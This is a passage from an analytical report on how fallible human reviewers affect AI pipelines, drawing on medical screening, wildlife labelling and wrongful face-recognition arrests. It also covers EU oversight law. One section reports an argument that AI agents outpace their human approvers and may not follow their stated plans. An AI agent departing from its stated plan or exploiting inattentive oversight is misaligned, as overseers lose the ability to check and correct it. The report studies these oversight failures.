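Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone, but the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change after AI extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would lower a detection rate of 28.3% to about 23%. That drop is nearly as large as Budzyń and colleagues reported. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

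Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after the software had been removed altogether, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it for other patients. If AI makes doctors less watchful only while they are used to having it, both results could be right. The result from Budzyń and colleagues would then matter more to a hospital that keeps its software, because its doctors would be in the same position whenever the software failed.

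Two other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI didn't decline over the three years after it was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it. Only six doctors took part, and the researchers analysed past records rather than assigning the training at random. Still, beginners may learn what to look for by seeing growths marked on the screen.

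Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a broader argument about AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human direction. They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared to take over when the machine fails. When an agent does the work, the person who has to approve its actions loses the practice that would have kept them skilled enough to judge those actions.

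Experts can fail to catch an agent's mistakes even if they have lost none of their skill. Agents produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who wrongly assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

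The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Its claim that overseeing AI weakens the overseer's abilities goes beyond what the colonoscopy studies support, and much of its other evidence comes from writing and programming rather than from judging images. Its most troubling suggestion is that the damage could compound. Developers train AI systems partly on people's reactions to their output, so careless approvals could teach the next version to repeat the mistakes people missed.

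## How accurate is the whole pipeline if the person can be wrong?

The effect of a person's mistakes depends on their role. They may confirm what software has flagged, decide the cases it could not classify confidently, or check every image alongside the software.

### Confirming what the software flags

As an illustration, suppose that software screens 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are positive. Its sensitivity, sₘ, is 95%, and it wrongly flags a share fₘ = 5% of the negatives. It therefore flags 950 positives and 4,950 negatives, and a person reviews only those 5,900 images. Let sₕ be the share of flagged positives that the reviewer confirms, and fₕ the share of flagged negatives that the reviewer confirms by mistake. An image ends up as a confirmed case only if the software flags it and the reviewer agrees, so the rates multiply:

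pipeline sensitivity = sₘ × sₕ

pipeline false positive rate = fₘ × fₕ

| Reviewer (illustrative) | Positives missed | False alarms | Confirmed cases that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 50 | 0 | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| sₕ = 90%, fₕ = 5% | 145 | about 248 | 855 of about 1,103 (78%) |
| sₕ = 90%, fₕ = 20% | 145 | 990 | 855 of 1,845 (46%) |

The 20% in the last row is plausible because the flagged negatives tend to look like positives. In the double-reading experiment on mammograms, second readers failed to correct about half of the first readers' false alarms.

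Better software can't recover the positives that the reviewer rejects. If the software flagged all 1,000 positives, this reviewer would still reject 100 of them. The multiplication is exact only if sₕ and fₕ are measured on flagged images. Values measured on ordinary images can be used instead only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, describe a much longer pipeline, which uses language models to review medical research in ten stages and requires a person to make a decision at five points. They calculate that if each stage were 95% accurate and errors were independent, the whole pipeline would be only 60% accurate (0.95¹⁰). They consider this far too pessimistic, partly because people correct errors, but they have no data on how many. Even if people removed every error at five of the stages, the other five would reduce accuracy to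 77% (0.95⁵). Their better argument is that many errors don't affect later stages and that ordinary statistical software does some of the work. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether human oversight makes this pipeline more or less accurate.

It could make a pipeline less accurate, because a reviewer who can change any answer can also spoil right ones. Let t be the share of answers that are right before review, a the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the reviewer corrects all the wrong answers they don't accept, review improves accuracy only when

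(1 − a) × (1 − t) > b × t

If the software is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its mistakes, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 2.6% of the right answers for the review to improve overall accuracy. If the software is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. The people who overruled a nearly perfect face-matching system far exceeded that limit.

### Deciding the cases the software defers

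In a deferral pipeline, the software decides a share c of the cases and gets a share r of those wrong. A person decides the rest and gets a share h of them wrong. The total error rate is

E = c·r + (1 − c)·h

As an illustration, if the software decides 90% of cases (c) with a 1% error rate (r), and the person decides the rest with a 15% error rate (h), then the software's errors affect 0.9% of all cases and the person's errors affect 1.5%, for a total error rate of 2.4%. More than 60% of the errors come from the person, who decides only a tenth of the cases.

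For their battery data, Zhu and colleagues use the formula c·r, which is the same equation with h set to zero. It would give 0.9% here, so a designer aiming for an error rate below 1% would wrongly think the pipeline had met the target.

Setting h to zero also makes deferral look better than it is. The calculated error rate then falls with every extra case sent to the person, and reaches zero when all of them are sent. If the software would get 30% of the deferred cases wrong, letting it decide every case would give a total error rate of 3.9%. Deferral would lower that by 3 percentage points if the person were perfect, but this person's mistakes reduce the improvement to 1.5 points.

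h has to be measured on the cases that the software defers. If an expert is wrong on 1.7% of easy cases and 15% of hard ones, and a tenth of all cases are hard, a test on a random sample would show an error rate of about 3%. Using 3% for h would give a total error rate of 1.2%, half the true figure.

Because h can change over time, as Mou and colleagues stress, the formula should use its average over deferred cases, not over hours. If most of these cases reach the expert late in the day, when the expert is tired, that average will be higher than the expert's average over the day.

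Studies of real pipelines seldom report h. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, ran an early deferral system on 623,333 new camera-trap pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The software accepted its own answer for 78.7% of them. Two experts checked 1,000 of the accepted answers and found 88.6% correct, so the software mislabeled about 9% of all the pictures (0.787 × 0.114). The other 21.3% needed human labels, and the paper gives no error rate for those. The researchers say the animals in some of these pictures can be nearly impossible to identify, for people as well as machines. If people got 15% of the deferred pictures wrong, the total error rate would be about 12%, and if they got 30% wrong, it would be about 15%.

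### When the software and the person miss the same thing

In other pipelines, the person looks at every image with the software's marks on it, so a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. People often multiply the two miss rates to find how often that happens, but the general formula is

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses | software misses)

The last term is the reader's miss rate on the cancers the software missed. It equals the reader's ordinary miss rate only if the reader and the software miss cancers independently.

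Among cancers that the software missed, readers in the Nottingham mammogram experiment missed 29% when they worked without the software and 61% when they worked with it. If the software misses 10% of all cancers, separate readings would leave 2.9% of cancers undetected by both, while readings with the software's marks visible would leave 6.1%. To make up for those extra 3.2 percentage points, the software would have to reduce the reader's misses by at least 3.6 percentage points among the 90% of cancers it marks. It may well do so, but we can't tell by multiplying two separate miss rates.

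Errors can overlap even when the reader never sees the software's answer, because some images are hard for both. Suppose half of the positives are in clear images, where the software and the reader each miss 2%, and half are in blurred images, where each misses 18%. Each misses 10% overall, so if their errors were fully independent, both would miss 1% of the positives. If their errors are independent only within each type of image, both miss 1.6%, the average of 0.02² and 0.18².

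The software can also make the same kind of mistake as people. When Hockerts and colleagues trained their models on the same number of volunteer-labelled pictures of every species, the models confused plains zebras with the rarer Grévy's zebras about equally often in both directions. When they used all the available pictures, most of which showed common species, the models mostly mistook the rare zebra for the common one, as the volunteers did. The same happened with two kinds of guineafowl. Since volunteers had labelled the pictures in both cases, the imbalance probably mattered more than wrong labels. A project that accepts a label whenever the model and the volunteers agree would still record some Grévy's zebras as plains zebras, with no disagreement to reveal the error.

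### When mistakes become training data

Developers often train the next version of the software on cases that people have confirmed. In the confirmation example with fₕ = 20%, more than half of the new "positive" training images would actually be negative.

A simple model shows how reviewers' errors can limit the software. Suppose the software's error rate is e, and the reviewer accepts a fraction a of its wrong answers and changes a fraction b of its right answers to wrong ones. The fraction of wrong labels after review is then a·e + b·(1 − e). If the next version of the software learns to repeat exactly those mistakes, that fraction becomes its error rate, and the cycle starts again.

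With illustrative values of a = 20% and b = 2%, software that starts with a 10% error rate improves to 3.8%, then 2.7%, and eventually settles at 2.4%. Software that starts at 1% gets worse until it reaches the same 2.4%. The final error rate is b / (1 − a + b), which depends only on the reviewer. If automation bias raised a to 60%, the final error rate would be 4.8%.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. In each round, the model generates new data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. The verifier can be a person or another model, and it judges the data by its own slightly wrong estimate of the relationship. Retraining helps at first because the verifier rejects the larger errors. In the long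 run, though, the model converges on the verifier's estimate instead of the truth. With a stricter verifier that has the same bias, the model converges on the same wrong estimate faster.

Their experiments matched the theory fairly well, though all of them used software rather than a person as the verifier. In one, a model that generates images of handwritten digits started with 500 real images, then retrained 40 times on the 10% of its own images that the verifier rated most realistic. It ended up almost as good as a model trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or began to get worse.

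A fallible human check is still likely to be much better than none. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained language models on radiology reports written by the previous version. After four rounds, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports. The share of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%. This was an extreme test, because the models saw no real reports after the first round. Adding real data and filtering out poor reports preserved much of the variety. The researchers call for mandatory human oversight but didn't include it among the remedies they compared.

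Models don't copy every wrong label, although the simple calculation assumes they do. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, which helps explain why Hockerts and colleagues got better results from labels on which some volunteers disagreed. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, and a model can exaggerate them. For example, if people label 55% of ambiguous faces "sad", a model that always gives the more likely answer would label all of them sad.

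*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found such an exaggeration in an experiment with faces. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and their answers were slightly biased. A neural network trained on these answers was more biased. New participants who saw the network's answers then became more biased, which didn't happen when people interacted only with other people. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that models are less likely to amplify a bias if they give each answer about as often as it occurs in their training data.

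There is also direct evidence that correcting labels improves the next model. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 27% of the test answers in a collection of questions about patients' medical risk scores were wrong or impossible to calculate. They then trained one model on the original answers and another on recalculated ones, with everything else the same. The second scored 13.5 percentage points higher on questions that doctors had answered. The task used text, and the original mistakes came largely from an older language model, so the experiment shows how much wrong labels can lower a model's accuracy but not how many of them a human reviewer would miss.

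Papers often don't report the rate of false confirmations, the a in the equation. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a pipeline in which clinicians marking signs of diabetic eye disease always start from the software's suggestions, and their corrections train the next version. It acknowledges the risk of automation bias but leaves the rate for future work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that the rate is not zero. People who checked AI-labelled tables of emissions data had a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work.

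Pipelines that use active learning ask people to label the images the model is least certain about, because it learns the most from them. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) warns that inaccurate labels lead to inaccurate models. In the deferral example, only 2.4% of all answers are wrong, but if a model learned from the expert's labels alone, 15% of its training labels would be wrong.

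### Why the damage may not show in tests

Developers may not notice these mistakes if the test labels contain them too. In an experiment in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of the labels wrong, as long as the same errors were in the training and test data.

The same problem can make software look more helpful to people than it is. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier. The classifier had learned from the labels in the same public collection as the X-rays. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. But a student who repeated a mistake that the classifier had learned from the labels would be marked right, and one who correctly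 disagreed would be marked wrong.

One radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels. They found 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the classifier's help and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The new grades may also be wrong, because the three graders agreed poorly before they discussed the cases (a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale). Still, the measured benefit depended so much on who supplied the labels that it is weak evidence that the classifier helped anyone find arthritis.

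### When human error is small enough to ignore

In a deferral pipeline, designers can ignore human error if its contribution to the total error rate, (1 − c)·h, is much smaller than the software's, c·r. This is always true when the human error rate h is much smaller than the software's error rate r and the software decides at least half of the cases. In Gorongosa, for example, an expert error rate of 4% on the deferred pictures would have added less than one percentage point to the software's 9%.

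In a confirmation pipeline, the reviewer's mistakes matter more for false alarms. A perfect reviewer would reject every false alarm, so any that remain are the reviewer's errors. For 99% of the confirmed cases in the first example to be real, the reviewer could wrongly confirm only about 9 of the 4,950 flagged negatives, or 0.17%. Fingerprint examiners came close to that rate in the latest FBI study, but passport officers' error rate was far higher.

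An independent second check can also make human error negligible. If a reader misses 5% of cancers and a blood test misses 10% regardless of how the scan looks, together they miss only 0.5%. A second reader would not give the same protection, because both readers could miss the same cancer on a blurred scan.

Otherwise, it depends on how people use the results. *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images* (2024) tested how wrong training labels affect what ecologists learn from pictures taken in an African savannah and an Asian forest. Estimates of how many species were present, where they lived and when they were active were still reliable with up to 10% of the labels wrong. Hockerts and colleagues object that the researchers spread the wrong labels evenly, while real mistakes are more common with difficult pictures and similar species. So 10% probably isn't a safe limit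 for a project that studies a rare antelope with a common look-alike.

Some uses require a much lower error rate. One missed match in the snow leopard example added five animals to the population estimate, and maps of where a species lives are sensitive to false sightings. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* found in simulations that the share of positive labels that were correct (the positive predictive value) was the strongest predictor of how accurately a statistical model estimated the share of sites that a species occupied. A single false sighting can make an empty site look occupied. Suppose cameras take 200 pictures at each of 100 sites where a species doesn't live, and a biologist labels 99.9% of the pictures correctly but mistakes the rest for that species. About 18 sites will then have at least one false record (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18).

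## What happens when police, hospitals and laws rely on human confirmation?

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag linked to the attack and sent an image of it to the FBI, which matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched him 24 hours a day, then arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone US authorities can detain to secure their testimony. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Spanish police told the FBI on 19 May that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. A judge released Mayfield the next day, after 14 days in custody, and the FBI apologised.

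Four experienced examiners had agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The FBI's software had searched the prints of more than 47 million people and returned 20 candidates, and Mayfield was fourth on the list. An FBI examiner matched the print to him, a retired FBI examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed. Kenneth Moses, an outside expert selected by Mayfield's lawyers and appointed by the court, later reached the same conclusion.

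### Why four confirmations were worth so little

The examiners who checked the match knew that a colleague had already declared it. The unit chief admitted that this had biased him, because he thought highly of both colleagues. He had reviewed their results instead of examining the print from the beginning.

It is less clear whether the same knowledge swayed the official verifier, because he declined to be interviewed and had kept no notes of his reasoning. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the same review, found no sign that his check was hasty. It also noted that Moses made the same mistake even though he had no FBI colleagues to please. The Inspector General therefore found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure.

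Moses' agreement is evidence against pressure from colleagues as the explanation, but he too knew the FBI's answer. He later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Nobody knows what he would have concluded if he hadn't been told that anyone had matched the two prints.

The Inspector General put more weight on how similar the prints were. The first examiner had marked 15 points of resemblance between the Madrid print and Mayfield's finger. Ten of them also corresponded roughly to points on Daoud's finger, which is extremely unusual for two different people. Everyone who compared the prints faced the same misleading resemblance, so their errors would probably have overlapped even if none had known the others' answers.

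The other five points matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous, and none was among the seven features the examiner had marked before the search. The Inspector General concluded that the examiner had seen these details in Mayfield's clear print and then read them back into the smudged one. The unit chief accepted them, so his review relied partly on evidence that the first examiner had unintentionally created.

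FBI examiners rarely disagreed with each other. The unit chief had held his post since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners' accuracy can't fully explain this. In the FBI's retest, examiners failed to repeat about one in ten of their own identifications, so verifiers judging afresh should have declined to confirm some correct matches too. The test prints may have been harder than ordinary casework, and colleagues may have settled some differences quietly, but the lack of disputes suggests that verifiers were inclined to confirm identifications.

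The FBI also had a chance to correct itself when the Spanish police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before asking why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. By then the match had led agents to investigate Mayfield, and the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. They hadn't known this when they made the match, but the Inspector General thought it probably contributed to their failure to reconsider.

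Some outside experts blamed the mistake on excessive faith in the search software. The Inspector General rejected this because Mayfield was only fourth on the software's list and the same examiner had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The software contributed by finding an exceptionally close look-alike. One fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a certification board recalled 25 to 30 wrong identifications, all but one of them from computer searches. We can't turn that into an error rate because we don't know how many correct identifications came from such searches. The Inspector General's recommendations included blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer.

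### Counting wrongful arrests after face searches

Face recognition has since led to a series of similar mistakes in the United States. Published counts range from eight cases to at least 16:

| Source | Wrongful arrests |
| --- | --- |
| The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) | at least 8 |
| Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) | 14 |
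| Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (September 2026) | at least 16 |

Most of the increase comes from new arrests and from old ones that became public only later. For example, Maryland police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, and she was arrested in June 2021. The ACLU publicised her case about five years later.

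The sources also differ in which cases they count and how they number them. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent cheque. The software had identified him correctly, but the bank had given police footage of the wrong customer. The Post counts him, while the ACLU's list of people arrested after false matches leaves him out. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon the fifteenth case, but the ACLU's list of 14 already includes him.

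None of these counts gives an error rate, because police rarely disclose that they used face recognition and nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests. The Post identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules.

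These 23 departments are not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold nationally. Not all the arrests were mistaken. In Florence, Kentucky, police made four such arrests, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty. The finding is about the missing check, and it suggests that ignoring the rule was common among departments whose records were good enough to show it.

### Robert Williams and the five people who could have stopped the case

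In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. King (2023) reconstructed what went wrong in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. Williams' lawyers paid King, but his account of events rests on police records and sworn testimony.

Michigan State Police searched 49 million images with two programs. Each returned 243 candidates, however weak the resemblance. One program ranked Williams's expired driving-licence photograph ninth but didn't return his newer one. The other program returned neither photograph. A separate search of the FBI's database produced no candidates.

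The software never declared that Williams was the thief. It put him on a list of look-alikes, almost all of whom, and perhaps all, were innocent. People then turned his place on that list into grounds for an arrest:

| Person | What they did | Why the check failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State police analyst | Picked Williams from 486 candidate images | The analyst rated the thief's image "poor" and had a clear view of only 5 of 13 facial features |
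| Analyst's supervisor | Approved the choice within four minutes | The supervisor saw only the two photographs, without the other candidates |
| Employee in Detroit's crime intelligence unit | Passed the result to the detective | Nobody in the unit compared the faces |
| Employee of the shop's security contractor | Picked Williams from six photographs | She had never seen the thief, only the same video that the police had |
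| Detective | Requested a warrant, writing that face recognition "came back with a hit" | The analyst's report stated that the result was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest |

King estimates that the thief's eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart in the image, which he considers too few to show features that could distinguish one person from another. Comparing the photographs more carefully could not have supplied the missing detail, so the right answer was to choose no one.

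In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the analyst described training from the FBI and a private company, and a method of comparing the eyes, nose, mouth and ears one by one. When a lawyer said that her search had "identified" Williams, she objected that it had only produced a lead. She wrote reports only when a comparison produced a lead, so her files would not show how often she had rejected a candidate.

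Her distinction between a lead and an identification is correct, but it left nobody responsible for the identification. The state police told the Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads. The detective relied on the lead and on a witness who had only watched the video. Each of them could believe that someone else was responsible for the real check.

### Confirmation that adds no evidence

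The photo lineup in the Williams case was less independent of the software's match than it looked. If software has searched millions of faces for a look-alike, a witness who finds that face familiar has mostly confirmed that the software found one. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. In St. Louis, the witness was a security guard whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first put Christopher Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. After a detective prompted him, he chose Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail.

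In other cases the only confirmation came from officers who compared the two photographs themselves. Police may also not be told that a match came from software. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams, but wrote to two other counties saying only that she had been "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives there could easily have assumed that someone who knew her had identified her.

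The ACLU (2024) argues that human review often worsens the unreliability of face recognition. That is hard to establish from wrongful arrests, which include only the cases where review failed. Without any review, police would have had 486 suspects for the watch theft. A stronger argument is that review can make weak evidence look strong. A ninth-place candidate becomes an analyst's lead, then a witness's choice, and finally a "hit" on a warrant request, although nobody has learned anything new about where the suspect was.

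One American case shows a human check working in one police department and failing in another. Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, ran the face on a fake identity card used in bank frauds through facial-recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. According to her lawsuit, they declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match. Detectives in neighbouring Fargo had the same match and did pursue her. Fargo's former police chief said the detectives had wrongly assumed that the software had also checked the bank's surveillance pictures, as Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports.

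A British case from January 2026 followed the American pattern. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that software had matched his photograph to security camera footage. Choudhury said the man in the footage was noticeably younger. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, adds that the photograph was more than four years older than the crime and that police had it only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

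People of Color in Tech (2026) reports that Thames Valley Police said an officer's visual assessment had also been a deciding factor. The officer could have spotted a bad match this way, but could not have confirmed that Choudhury was in Milton Keynes. Choudhury had been working at the time of the burglary, which police could have checked before they arrested him.

US courts have begun to object to arrests based on AI alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a fraudulent cheque after a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective in the case worked in Florence, where the Post had found four arrests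 without corroboration.

This is an early ruling by one judge, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling also does not settle how to treat an officer who compares the photographs and agrees with the software. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams closed much of that gap. Its police may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup, or hold a lineup based only on such a lead.

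### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in policing and medicine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

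Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as identifying someone from security camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver can therefore cover much of the work in which a false match does the most harm.

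An analyst and a supervisor both approved the match to Robert Williams, so it would have met a requirement for two people to confirm it. Article 14 requires them to do so "separately", and whether the match would have complied depends on what that word means. The supervisor's four-minute check might have been enough if each person only has to look at the images. It would have failed if the second person must not know the first one's answer, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. Article 26 also bars police from making decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on a face search of recorded footage.

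The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date when most of these duties would begin. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. Anyone who needs to comply should therefore check the amended text for the current date.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often the reviewers are right. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to the AI system itself. Organisations that use the system must choose competent, trained reviewers, but don't have to test them on cases with known answers. A regulator could still argue that oversight can't be effective without evidence of the reviewers' accuracy.

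Some rules do require measuring the person's performance. US regulations require mammography clinics to follow up positive readings and to calculate figures for each radiologist, including the share of women recalled and the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer. These figures are much closer to what a pipeline's designer needs, but they leave out sensitivity, because clinics don't have to trace every woman whose mammogram a radiologist called normal.

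In American medicine, a doctor's involvement can be a reason for lighter regulation. Congress exempted from medical device regulation some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. For other software, it rests on the assumption that a doctor who can check the reasoning will do so.

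### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

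Crootof, Kaminski and Price also criticize lawmakers for often assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, when it can just as easily combine their weaknesses or create new kinds of error. They want the law to define the person's role and provide the conditions for carrying it out.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad when the algorithms analyze images. In one experiment, second readers of mammograms dismissed about half of the false alarms, and police in West Fargo rejected a bad match. His proposal still makes sense, because evidence from the actual workplace would show whether an agency's reviewers can catch errors.

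His worry about blame is clearest in hospitals. When the software had overlooked a cancer, readers in the Nottingham experiment were about twice as likely to miss it with the software as without it. About half of these misses with the software were therefore cancers they would have found alone. Yet in a patient's file, each would appear as a mistake by the radiologist who signed the report.

A court deciding whether the radiologist was negligent would normally ask whether a reasonably careful colleague could have made the same error. If the software would also have swayed most colleagues, the radiologist may escape blame, and the patient might then have to bring a claim against the hospital or the software's maker. But if a radiologist overrules the software and its mark was right, the mark remains on record and will look obvious to a jury that knows about the cancer. Agreeing with the software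 may therefore seem safer, even to a radiologist who doubts it.

In the police cases, Osorio is suing the detective, and Lipps is suing both a detective and the city of Fargo. Lipps notes in her complaint that makers of face recognition software tell customers to corroborate every lead, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Such warnings benefit the makers by shifting responsibility to users. But a detective usually has time to check whether a suspect was in the state where the crime occurred, so it is fair to expect that check. It is much less fair to blame a reviewer for an error that nobody in that position could reliably have caught, such as the software's failure to mark a faint tumour.

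### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

Suppose a reviewer adds nothing to accuracy. There may still be good reasons to keep one. Crootof and colleagues list several, such as giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected and slowing a process down. Most of these depend on the reviewer doing something more than approving whatever the software proposes:

| Reason for review | What the reviewer must do | What is left if they approve everything |
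| --- | --- | --- |
| Accountability | Have a real chance to refuse | A name to blame |
| Appeal | Look at the case again and give reasons | Nothing, unless someone else hears the appeal |
| Dignity | Consider the individual | The appearance of being heard |
| Unusual cases | Notice what the designers didn't foresee | Nothing |
| Slowing the process | Take time over each case | Some delay |

Human confirmation still provides limited accountability. A court can see from the signature whom to question, and someone who signs without looking may deserve blame for that. But punishing this person won't prevent the next mistake if the employer allows only four seconds per image or expects everyone to agree with the machine.

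Dignity is the hardest of these to test, because people disagree about what it requires. One view is that nobody should lose their liberty unless another person has thought about their case. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't meet that standard, and may make matters worse by giving the impression that somebody has. Even careful thought isn't enough if the reviewer has no power to change the outcome. Choudhury said that officers laughed about how little he resembled the suspect and told him he shouldn't be in custody, according to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*. Police still held him for more than nine hours.

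Human confirmation slows a system down, and this delay is the only benefit that doesn't depend on the reviewer's good judgment. If an officer must approve each arrest, a software fault can't lead a police department to make thousands of arrests overnight. The delay limits how many people a fault can harm, but it does little for the individual, whose case may be the first in the queue.

The case for human review is strongest in appeals and unusual cases, because a person can ask for information that the software never had. In the Miami case, the software matched Vernau's face correctly, but somebody had to check the time of his transaction to discover that he was a customer cashing a legitimate cheque. In the Lipps case, her lawyer produced bank records that supported her claim to have been in Tennessee. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge then agreed to drop the charges, a decision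 that did not require skill at comparing faces. By then she had been in custody for more than five months, partly, according to court records, over unrelated probation violations.

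## How can a fallible expert be used well?

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) says recent results contradict the "fundamental theorem of informatics", the common expectation that a person and a computer together will outperform either one alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination scored roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone, but roughly 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone.

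The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One research team in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision, so these results mostly describe pipelines with a final human stage.

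The same team later repeated the review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. For this review, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

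### Images that software reads better

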